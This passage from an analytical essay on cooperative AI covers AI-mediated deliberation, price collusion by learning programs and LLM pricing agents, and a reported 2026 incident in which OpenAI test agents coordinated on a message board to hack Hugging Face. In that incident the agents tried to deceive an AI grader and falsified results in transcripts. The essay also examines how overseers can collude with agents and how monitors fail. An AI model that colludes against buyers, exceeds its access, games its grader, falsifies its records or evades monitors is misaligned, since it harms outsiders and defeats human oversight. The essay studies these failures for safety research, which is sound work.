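The evidence is much stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not shift. Participants heard no expert testimony, which a full citizens' assembly would normally include. They answered the final survey immediately after the discussions, so the results don't show whether the shifts lasted.

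### Agreeing on a statement and acting on it

These experiments measured whether people liked a statement and whether their views converged, not whether groups made better decisions or anyone's life improved. Participants also lost nothing by agreeing, because nobody had to pay a tax or give up a benefit as a result of what the group wrote.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which public deliberation did affect people's lives, though without AI. American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rules that decide who receives a donated kidney. According to the scholar David Robinson, the new rules improved more people's health and allocated kidneys more fairly. The process took 20 years. Drafting text was probably a small part of that, so an AI system that drafts in seconds might not have shortened it much.

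Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that deliberative approaches tend to overlook organised factions that compete for power. If a party wins votes by keeping a dispute alive, its leaders may reject a statement that most of its supporters would accept. Better drafting can reveal common ground that people have missed, but it does little to resolve this kind of conflict.

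Some disputes also depend on facts, which people can't settle by agreeing on a statement. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, two camps of researchers disagreed about how people perceive the number of minorities around them. Language models identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments, which the researchers refined and carried out. The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study didn't include a collaboration without AI for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the AI helped.

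### People who never meet

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks friction and emotional responses help people understand each other's values. The 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust those they disagreed with, so the participants may have found wording they could all accept while the tension between them remained.

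In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that people may lose the chance to build trust and empathy, but reply that privacy also lets people say what they think without worrying how others will judge them. In surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They add that meeting in person benefits only those in the room, while a digital process could include many more of the people a decision affects. This is a good reason to accept less contact when the alternative is leaving people out, but it is less convincing for a village council or a divorcing couple, who could easily meet and will have to deal with each other afterwards.

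AI can also help people who talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on policy. The Habermas Machine brought people's positions closer, but there was no evidence that they respected each other more. The better kind of help depends on whether a group needs a joint text or its members need to live with their differences.

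*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, in which some groups' members reflected with a chatbot before a discussion. The quality of their discussions was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that did not reflect first, which would put a typical chatbot group above about 62% of those without reflection. It was 0.27 standard deviations higher than in groups whose members reflected without AI. The gain was largest where people disagreed. *Agora* (2026) has people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on human voices, instead of having a system write it for them.

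Critics also question whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a useful statement can also describe where the group agrees and where it still differs.

### Persuasion and trust

An AI mediator that people regard as neutral could influence them more than a human mediator could. Sætra worries that they will examine its statements less critically. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern about the Habermas Machine, suggesting that participants may have trusted it because they misunderstood how it worked. Researchers could test this by showing people identical statements, some attributed to a human and some to an AI.

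If people who dislike or distrust AI stay away, the group will no longer represent the public, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, write of a "new deliberative divide".

Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements could explain the shifts in opinion in the sample that resembled the public. Groups that received more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is some reassurance about accidental bias, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the system to favour one side.

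Ordinary chatbots change people's views as well. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. On average, views moved in similar directions to those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with each other and questioned experts. The polls had also brought participants' opinions closer together, but the chats did not.

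### Alignment with people who disagree

When a system's principals want different things, no statement can do exactly what each of them intends, and the designer has to decide how to combine their wishes. Suppose five people discuss the voting age and would rate three statements as follows, out of 10:

| | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 and teach more politics |
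|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Beth | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Carlos | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Dana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eve | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 26 | 22 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Adding up the ratings favours the first statement. Comparing only the lowest rating each statement receives, a rule philosophers associate with John Rawls, favours the third. The second statement wins under the Schulze method, because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, and under Nash welfare, which multiplies the ratings. All four rules treat the five people equally, but they select three different statements.

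An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used rules that combined ratings. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings partly because ratings reward exaggeration. If Dana reported ratings of 0, 9 and 10 instead of 1, 3 and 5, the second statement would have the highest total and she would avoid the outcome she likes least. Her ranking would be the same, so this exaggeration would gain her nothing under the Schulze method. People can still mislead the system by writing opinions they don't hold, and the 2026 paper calls for research on how to detect or discourage this.

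Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence if the system predicts some people's preferences more accurately than others'. Suppose that, given two statements, it predicts Amir's preference correctly 90% of the time and Eve's 60% of the time. Amir's predicted vote helps him in 90% of cases and hurts him in 10%, a net effect of 80 percentage points. The net effect for Eve is 20 points, so Amir has four times her influence. Language models may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the system's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct them.

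When a system serves several people, alignment therefore has to cover how it treats them as well as what it produces. The system should represent each person about equally well, combine their views by a rule they have accepted, and let them correct or reject the result. They may also disagree about the rule, since Amir does better if ratings are added up and Dana does better if the rule protects the least satisfied person. People can agree on a rule more easily before they know which question will come up.

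### Who controls the mediator

Whoever runs the system can influence the result even if every vote is counted correctly. If the system never proposed lowering the age for local elections only, the first statement would beat the third by three votes to two. A participant could suggest the missing option in a critique, but only if they thought of it.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández points out that a language model wrote the questions for the Habermas Machine and its designers removed those they considered unsuitable. In a real political process, these choices would set the agenda. He also suspects that Google benefits from publicising a harmless use of AI, because people who see less risk in AI will demand less regulation. That would be a reason for independent scrutiny, but not evidence that the system is biased.

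Tessler and colleagues made their questions and the participants' responses public, which helps outsiders check the work. Their 2026 paper leaves open who should train and operate such a system. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) make a similar criticism of a programme in which OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found assumptions that the teams shared but rarely stated, and they encourage forms of participation that start outside the technology industry.

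Control matters more as groups get larger, because participants can no longer read everything the system is meant to summarise. The experiments had at most five people in each discussion. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 tables of ten, grouped into ten clusters. The system would find common ground within each table, then among the tables in each cluster, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statements at every stage.

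Grouping can distort the result, however. If each stage followed a bare majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000 (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). Assigning people to tables at random makes this very unlikely, and a system that looks for common ground should give the other 784 some weight. But someone who could choose the seating would have a lot of power over the result.

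Larger groups also require more people to spend time reading and writing. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators work faster but don't reduce this burden, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would bring back the problem the office traders had with their agents. A representative may misunderstand what its principal wants, and a principal who has stopped reading the drafts is unlikely to notice.

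## Pricing agents that keep prices high

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise and reject what the system wrote, but people outside an agreement have no such protection. Price fixing is the standard example of how better cooperation among those inside an agreement can leave outsiders poorer.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 a unit to make, and buyers purchase 10 − *p* units in total at price *p*. If one seller charges more than 2, the other can take all the customers by charging slightly less, so competition pushes the price down to 2. If the sellers cooperate, they do best at a price of 6, where their joint profit, (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*), is highest. The buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, which is (10 − *p*)²/2.

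| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (competition) | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 (full collusion) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

When the price rises from 2 to 6, the sellers gain 16 and the buyers lose 24. The difference of 8 is the value lost on four units that buyers no longer purchase, even though those units are worth more to them than they cost to make. The change is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, but for society it fails even the looser Kaldor–Hicks standard, because the sellers' gains are too small to fully compensate the buyers.

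A price of 4 lowers total wealth by only 2, but the buyers lose 14. Partial collusion therefore looks almost harmless to someone who considers only the total. If the buyers are poorer than the people who own the sellers, it can reduce well-being by more than you would infer from the total.

Each seller is tempted to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At a price of 6, each earns 8 a round. A seller that charges slightly less earns almost 16 and leaves the other with nothing. But if the other responds by charging 2 for a while, both earn nothing in those rounds. One such round cancels the gain from undercutting, and a second turns it into a loss. Two sellers that expect such a response can keep the price at 6 without communicating.

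### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much each possible price will earn, now and later, in each situation. After every period, it corrects one entry:

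new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, is the value of the next period relative to the present one. Each of two sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, giving each 225 situations and 3,375 entries to learn. The programs first chose prices at random, then increasingly picked the price they estimated to be best. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

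The two products differed slightly, so even competing sellers could charge more than the unit cost of 1. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs' profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings.

High prices could simply mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy. In more than 95% of cases, the other program's response made the cut unprofitable. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the program that had cut its price lost 3–4% of its long-run profit. After a small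 cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is consistent with punishment but not with a drift back to the old price.

The high prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. Programs without memory, which couldn't respond to a price cut, charged close to competitive prices. So did programs that gave little weight to the future.

Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain fell from 85% of the possible maximum with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Undercutting is more tempting in a larger group because each seller gives up a smaller share of the joint profit to capture the whole market. Early experiments with people rarely found unspoken collusion among three sellers and almost never found it among four, although some later experiments found as much collusion as these programs showed.

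The main practical objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every minute, that would take about 19 months in a market where nothing else changed. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would want to lose money on random prices while their software learned.

### Language models with ordinary instructions

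A language model needs no such training period, because a company can give it instructions in plain English and start using it at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents into essentially the same market for 300 periods. Before setting each price, an agent received up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It had no information about how demand worked or whether its competitor was a computer. The agents could not exchange messages.

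Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but wrote two versions of the rest of the instructions. In one, they told the agents to explore different strategies without undermining profitability. In the other, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to monopoly level, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would choose. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When asked, the agents with the first version correctly described the effect of lower prices, so they had not overlooked it. A shopkeeper could choose either wording without realising that it would affect what customers pay.

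Telling the agents that early profits were better than late ones also did little to lower prices. Sellers that care less about the future should be more willing to undercut, since the punishment comes later. But when Fish and colleagues added this statement to the second version, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have led the models to plan for it.

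To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, but each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

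The evidence that these agents punished each other is weaker than it is for the Q-learning programs. With the first version of the instructions, if a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average. With the second version, it was only about a fifth of a cent lower. These averages come from ordinary price movements, so they may understate the reaction to a sudden large cut. Still, the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that would have been very mild.

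Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices that rewards and punishments sustain, while Fish and colleagues use it for any high prices that learning programs reach without human design. Buyers pay the same either way, but how long the high prices last probably depends on whether rewards and punishments sustain them. If competitors barely react to lower prices, a seller that tries them may find them more profitable. When an agent with the first set of instructions competed with an agent with the second set, the second agent charged less and earned more, although both charged more than the competitive price.

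In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. That is less than GPT-4 achieved with the same instructions, but the problem remained after two years of progress.

AI agents can also hurt sellers. In a repeated auction with two bidders who valued the item equally, competition should have pushed the bids up to its full value. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5% of that value at the auctioneer's expense. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

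### When agents can talk

Anthropic tested larger groups in its August 2026 report on multi-agent systems. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which part of the market each would serve. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

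Anthropic then removed every direct way for the agents to communicate. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed those prices.

Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since sellers with the same costs would also match if they competed the price down to cost. The effect on buyers depends on how far the price stayed above the wholesale price of 10, but Anthropic published no price levels or numbers of runs for this experiment. The written price floors in the first version are much clearer evidence of collusion. The second version suggests that banning private messages would not be enough to prevent it, because sellers can get the information they need from the prices themselves.

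Buyers need to see prices to compare them, but visible prices also let sellers notice and respond to a price cut. Amazon, for example, lets software look up the current and past prices of any product. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of collusion among learning programs depends on timing and on what each can observe. Market designers might help by delaying when sellers see each other's prices, if customers could still see them immediately.

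### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers which stations adopted it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices, because the researchers had no list of adopters. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the paper uses adoption by a brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

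In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs) only where stations had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose 28% when both did. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents a litre to the pump price.

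If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Margins rose only where both competitors used the software, which makes weaker competition a more likely explanation. Two of the study's researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude that the software "may have softened competition". However, the researchers had to infer which stations used it, and those stations may have used different products under the same general name. The software also predates today's language models, so the result shows that automated pricing can coincide with higher margins in a real market, but not that companies' chatbots are having the same effect now.

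Critics of the laboratory studies doubted that companies would use programs that take so long to train and that competitors can easily exploit. Language models remove the need for long training, but they may still be easy to exploit, given how little Fish and colleagues' agents reacted to price cuts. Real markets also have new competitors, changing products and customers who bargain. Calvano and colleagues found that random changes in demand reduced collusion only somewhat, with profit gains still at 70–80% of the maximum, but such changes are a small part of what real businesses face. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of time.

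Use of such software is growing. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others, which found that AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Faster markup growth alone is weak evidence of collusion, because a better pricing tool can also raise the profits of a firm with no competitors.

Buyers' own agents may protect them less than they hope. An agent that compares every offer saves its buyer nothing if all the sellers charge the same high price. *Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso on how platforms and sellers can harm consumers without any agreement among themselves, by separately learning to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

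### Proving an agreement

In the United States, the main federal rule on collusion is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Concerted practices include coordination looser than an agreement, but they still require some contact between firms. As of late 2026, both rules let a company watch its competitors' prices and respond to them on its own, so high prices that move together are not enough to prove an offence.

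These rules cover people who agree on a price and use software to keep to it. They may also cover companies that adopt the same program to steady prices. Fish and colleagues cite the law firm Winston & Strawn, which warns clients that it is a "red flag" to choose software on the understanding that competitors use it and that it will help coordinate prices. But two companies that separately tell a language model to maximise profit have not agreed on anything. Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such unspoken collusion would escape a policy that typically targets explicit agreements.

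Evidence of intent would also be hard to find. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not. A merchant given that assurance could honestly deny wanting to fix prices, and so could every competitor. In Anthropic's first experiment, investigators would at least have had written price floors, though it is uncertain whether a court would treat an agent's message as its owner's agreement. Once the private channel was gone, investigators would have had only a public list of prices.

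A law could regulate prices directly, but the regulator would need to know the sellers' costs. In the example above, 6 is the collusive price if a unit costs 2 and the competitive price if a unit costs 6. Regulating the agents' instructions is no easier, because Fish and colleagues' two versions of the instructions both look innocent, and the attempt to discourage collusion through wording made no difference.

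Investigators can at least run software again. They could force one program to lower its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see how the other responds. A seller that matches a price cut may just be competing, but one that responds to a small cut with a much larger one is probably punishing it. This test would catch Calvano and colleagues' programs but might well miss Fish and colleagues' agents, which hardly reacted to each other even though they charged high prices.

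Making pricing programs public might not help either. Winston & Strawn advises companies to keep theirs secret, because regulators could treat disclosure as a way of communicating with competitors. The concern has some basis in theory. Agents that can read each other's code can make credible promises, and the economist Salcedo argued in 2015 that pricing programs that can decode each other will inevitably collude. Calvano and colleagues consider the practical relevance of his result controversial, since it requires the programs to stay unchanged while their competitors study them.

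### Whose welfare counts

If joint welfare means only the sellers' welfare, agents that fix prices have cooperated successfully. They may also be well aligned, since many owners would welcome the extra profit. Alignment has failed only if the owner would have objected, like the merchant who asked for an assurance first.

In their founding paper, Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this danger with criminals who use reputation systems to trade with each other, students who share exam answers, and bidders who collude in an auction. They point out that competition can reward effort, reveal private information and put resources to good use, so societies have reason to forbid some kinds of cooperation. They leave open when greater cooperative ability does more good than harm.

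Price fixing does not fit their hope that the gains from cooperation will outweigh the harm to outsiders, since the sellers gain 16 and the buyers lose 24. Giving buyers cooperative skill too would only partly help. Suppose the buyers' agents jointly offered the colluding sellers a lump sum of 20 to sell at a price of 2. The sellers would get 20 instead of 16, the buyers would keep 12 instead of 8, and the waste would disappear. But competition would have left the buyers with 32. Bargaining that starts from a collusive price can benefit both sides and still leave most of the money with the sellers.

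Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may be more useful for cooperation than for coercion. That would not separate good agreements from bad ones here, because a price-fixing contract is also a joint commitment. It is harmful because of its effect on people who never signed it.

Dafoe's later comparison with trade, in which new partners displace old ones, also fits price fixing badly. Suppose a shop buys a part for $8 from a new supplier instead of paying $10 to its old one, which spent $9 on making it. The old supplier, now an outsider, loses a profit of $1, but the shop saves $2 and the new supplier presumably gains too. The participants gain more than the outsider loses because the part now costs less to make. Price fixing doesn't lower production costs, and it leaves useful goods unsold. The comparison is therefore a good reply to a supplier who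 has lost a customer, but it doesn't justify the harm to customers when suppliers stop competing.

A test of cooperative skill in markets would need a rule for whose gains count. If it counted only the sellers' profit, the highest score would go to agents that charge 6. If it counted only the buyers' surplus, as Microsoft's simulated marketplace did, the highest score would go to agents that give the goods away, which is worth 50 to the buyers but costs the sellers 20. If it counted both equally, a price of 2 would score highest, but charging 4 and giving the goods away would both score 30. Compared with a price of 2, charging 4 leaves the buyers 14 worse off, while giving the goods away leaves the sellers 20 worse off.

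## The agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face

When pricing agents collude, they harm the customers of the firms they serve. In July 2026, a much larger group of about 700 agents cooperated against the wishes of their own developer, OpenAI. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and each agent was supposed to work alone, but they joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

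Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and did not permit them to access the internet or each other. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

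OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In a training run on 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a request for it on a software service that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

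| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board and asks for ideas. More than 50 agents join within hours. |
| 9 July | A newly launched agent takes over the first one's research and assigns work to many others. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds drop their other projects to join in. |
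| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of its internal data.

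### Deceiving a judge that did not exist

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these for full marks. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an AI judge would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this judge, which OpenAI had not set up.

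METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or reach it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI, however, says the agents were looking for solutions. METR did not check the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart, so its ranking is tentative.

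A solution to one task helps only the agents that have that task, but a way to deceive the judge would have helped them all. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help find such a way. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 400 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group's expected number of passes would rise by 0.35 (0.4 minus 0.05), but the agent itself would gain nothing. METR saw agents volunteer for experiments of this kind and did not notice any free-riding. It also saw agents recruit others that had little of their budget left, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them.

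The group developed rules as it grew. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off, and vetoed each other's plans. The rules didn't always work, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The group never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied. Still, these agents solved problems of trust and shared effort that many groups in the fishing and public-goods games had failed to solve.

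Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

### What METR could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They had no mandate to examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the company's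 safeguards were adequate.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed them to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code that it described as harmless. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

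The records may also be incomplete. At least 96 of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts. METR found no large-scale falsification, but acknowledged that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace.

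### When AI systems oversee each other

The attack is relevant to what may be the strongest safety objection to cooperative AI, which is that agents skilled at cooperating could collude with the AI systems meant to oversee them. Dafoe counts this among the field's biggest drawbacks, and he noted in his interview with 80,000 Hours that some safety techniques have several overseers vote.

Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and a majority vote decides. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2.8%. If there is also a 5% chance that they all collude with the agent, the share they miss rises to about 7.7%. Using nine overseers would reduce it to about 5.1%, but to get below 5%, the developer would have to make collusion less likely, however many overseers there were.

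The agents on the message board were willing to work together against an AI judge, which is direct evidence for part of this objection. They had no chance to persuade a real overseer to join them, because OpenAI's usual monitors were not watching. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the records and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company also believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

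These results suggest that a separate AI overseer can catch agents that write their plans openly. They are weaker evidence about agents that know an overseer is reading and try to hide from it or win it over. The agents in July made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and METR doesn't know why they assumed the judge would not see it. The analysis agents' leniency is weak evidence that an overseer can drift towards the views of those it reads about, even when nobody is trying to influence it.

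Dafoe calls cooperative skill a dual-use capability, but he still favours the research because he expects a general rise in skill to do more good than harm. The Hugging Face case shows one way that expectation can fail. The agents passed every discovery to each other within hours, while OpenAI's on-call staff knew about a message board but their leaders did not learn of its significance for weeks. Better cooperation helps safety only if the people and systems responsible for oversight improve as well.

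However, the case gives little reason to blame cooperative AI research for the agents' skill. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to each other through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Ordinary commercial training had taught the agents that working together was useful, but had not reliably taught them when it was allowed.

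### The foundation's four lessons

On the day the two reports came out, Anderson published four lessons for the Cooperative AI Foundation, drawn from this attack and two other incidents. METR's findings were not yet available, so they are a useful check on those lessons.

Anderson argues that many safety properties of single agents do not carry over to groups. One such property is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Two agents might each allow this, but if their job is to keep a service running, each might restart the other whenever it stops. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

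The Hugging Face attack supports this lesson for abilities more than for intentions. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often because some members gave up their own chances. But most of the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, and an agent in training had tried to get around its internet restrictions on 8 May, before the first known message. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a better example of well-behaved agents that become dangerous only together. A hacking group had Claude divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies of Claude, so a monitor that judged each task separately could approve them all.

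Anderson also warns that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to follow. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the first success. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some of this agreement arose because the agents had similar problems. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The 1,200 agents there were also a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. The evidence therefore shows that failures were highly correlated among agents that had similar problems and could read each other's messages, not that all copies of a model go wrong at once. Removing impossible tasks would reduce the problems that agents share, and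 closing improvised channels would reduce the spread of failures between them. Anderson's suggestion to use monitors from a different family of models is also sensible, especially given METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence is weakest for Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals. The reasoning is that an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit than one with a modest goal it can pursue alone. Groups that survive attempts to remove them should also be the most persistent. Anderson calls the evidence from this incident mixed, because the agents wanted only to pass their test. METR's account supports that judgement. The agents' methods became far more ambitious, growing from a request for help to an attack on a company, but their purpose hardly changed. New agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI erased it, so its return doesn't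 show that the original group persisted. OpenAI notes that the new agents' model had trained while such a board was available, so they had probably learned the habit.

Anderson's final lesson is that training against one kind of failure can worsen another, as discussed earlier for the agents that shared a software project. The attack fits the concern that agents trained to take orders may defer to a group, since about a quarter of the agents METR classified had joined partly because another agent assigned them work. Training against exploitation also has risks. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

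The message board showed several of these failures at once. While colluding against the scorer, agents also overwrote each other's files, impersonated each other by accident and ignored requests to wait. Training them only to coordinate better would have fixed these problems but also made the collusion more effective.

### Separating cooperation from collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation addresses dual use through differential progress. It prioritizes skills that raise welfare in many settings over skills that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Many skills have both beneficial and harmful uses.

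| Ability or tool | Use in beneficial cooperation | Use in collusion or coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding other agents | Finding a deal that suits both sides | Predicting what an overseer will miss |
| Making credible commitments | Keeping agreements | Making threats, or holding a cartel together |
| Proving identity | Knowing whom one is dealing with | Keeping impostors out of a secret group |
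| Detecting hidden communication | Stopping agents from acting against their principals | Little direct use, though agents could learn to avoid detection |
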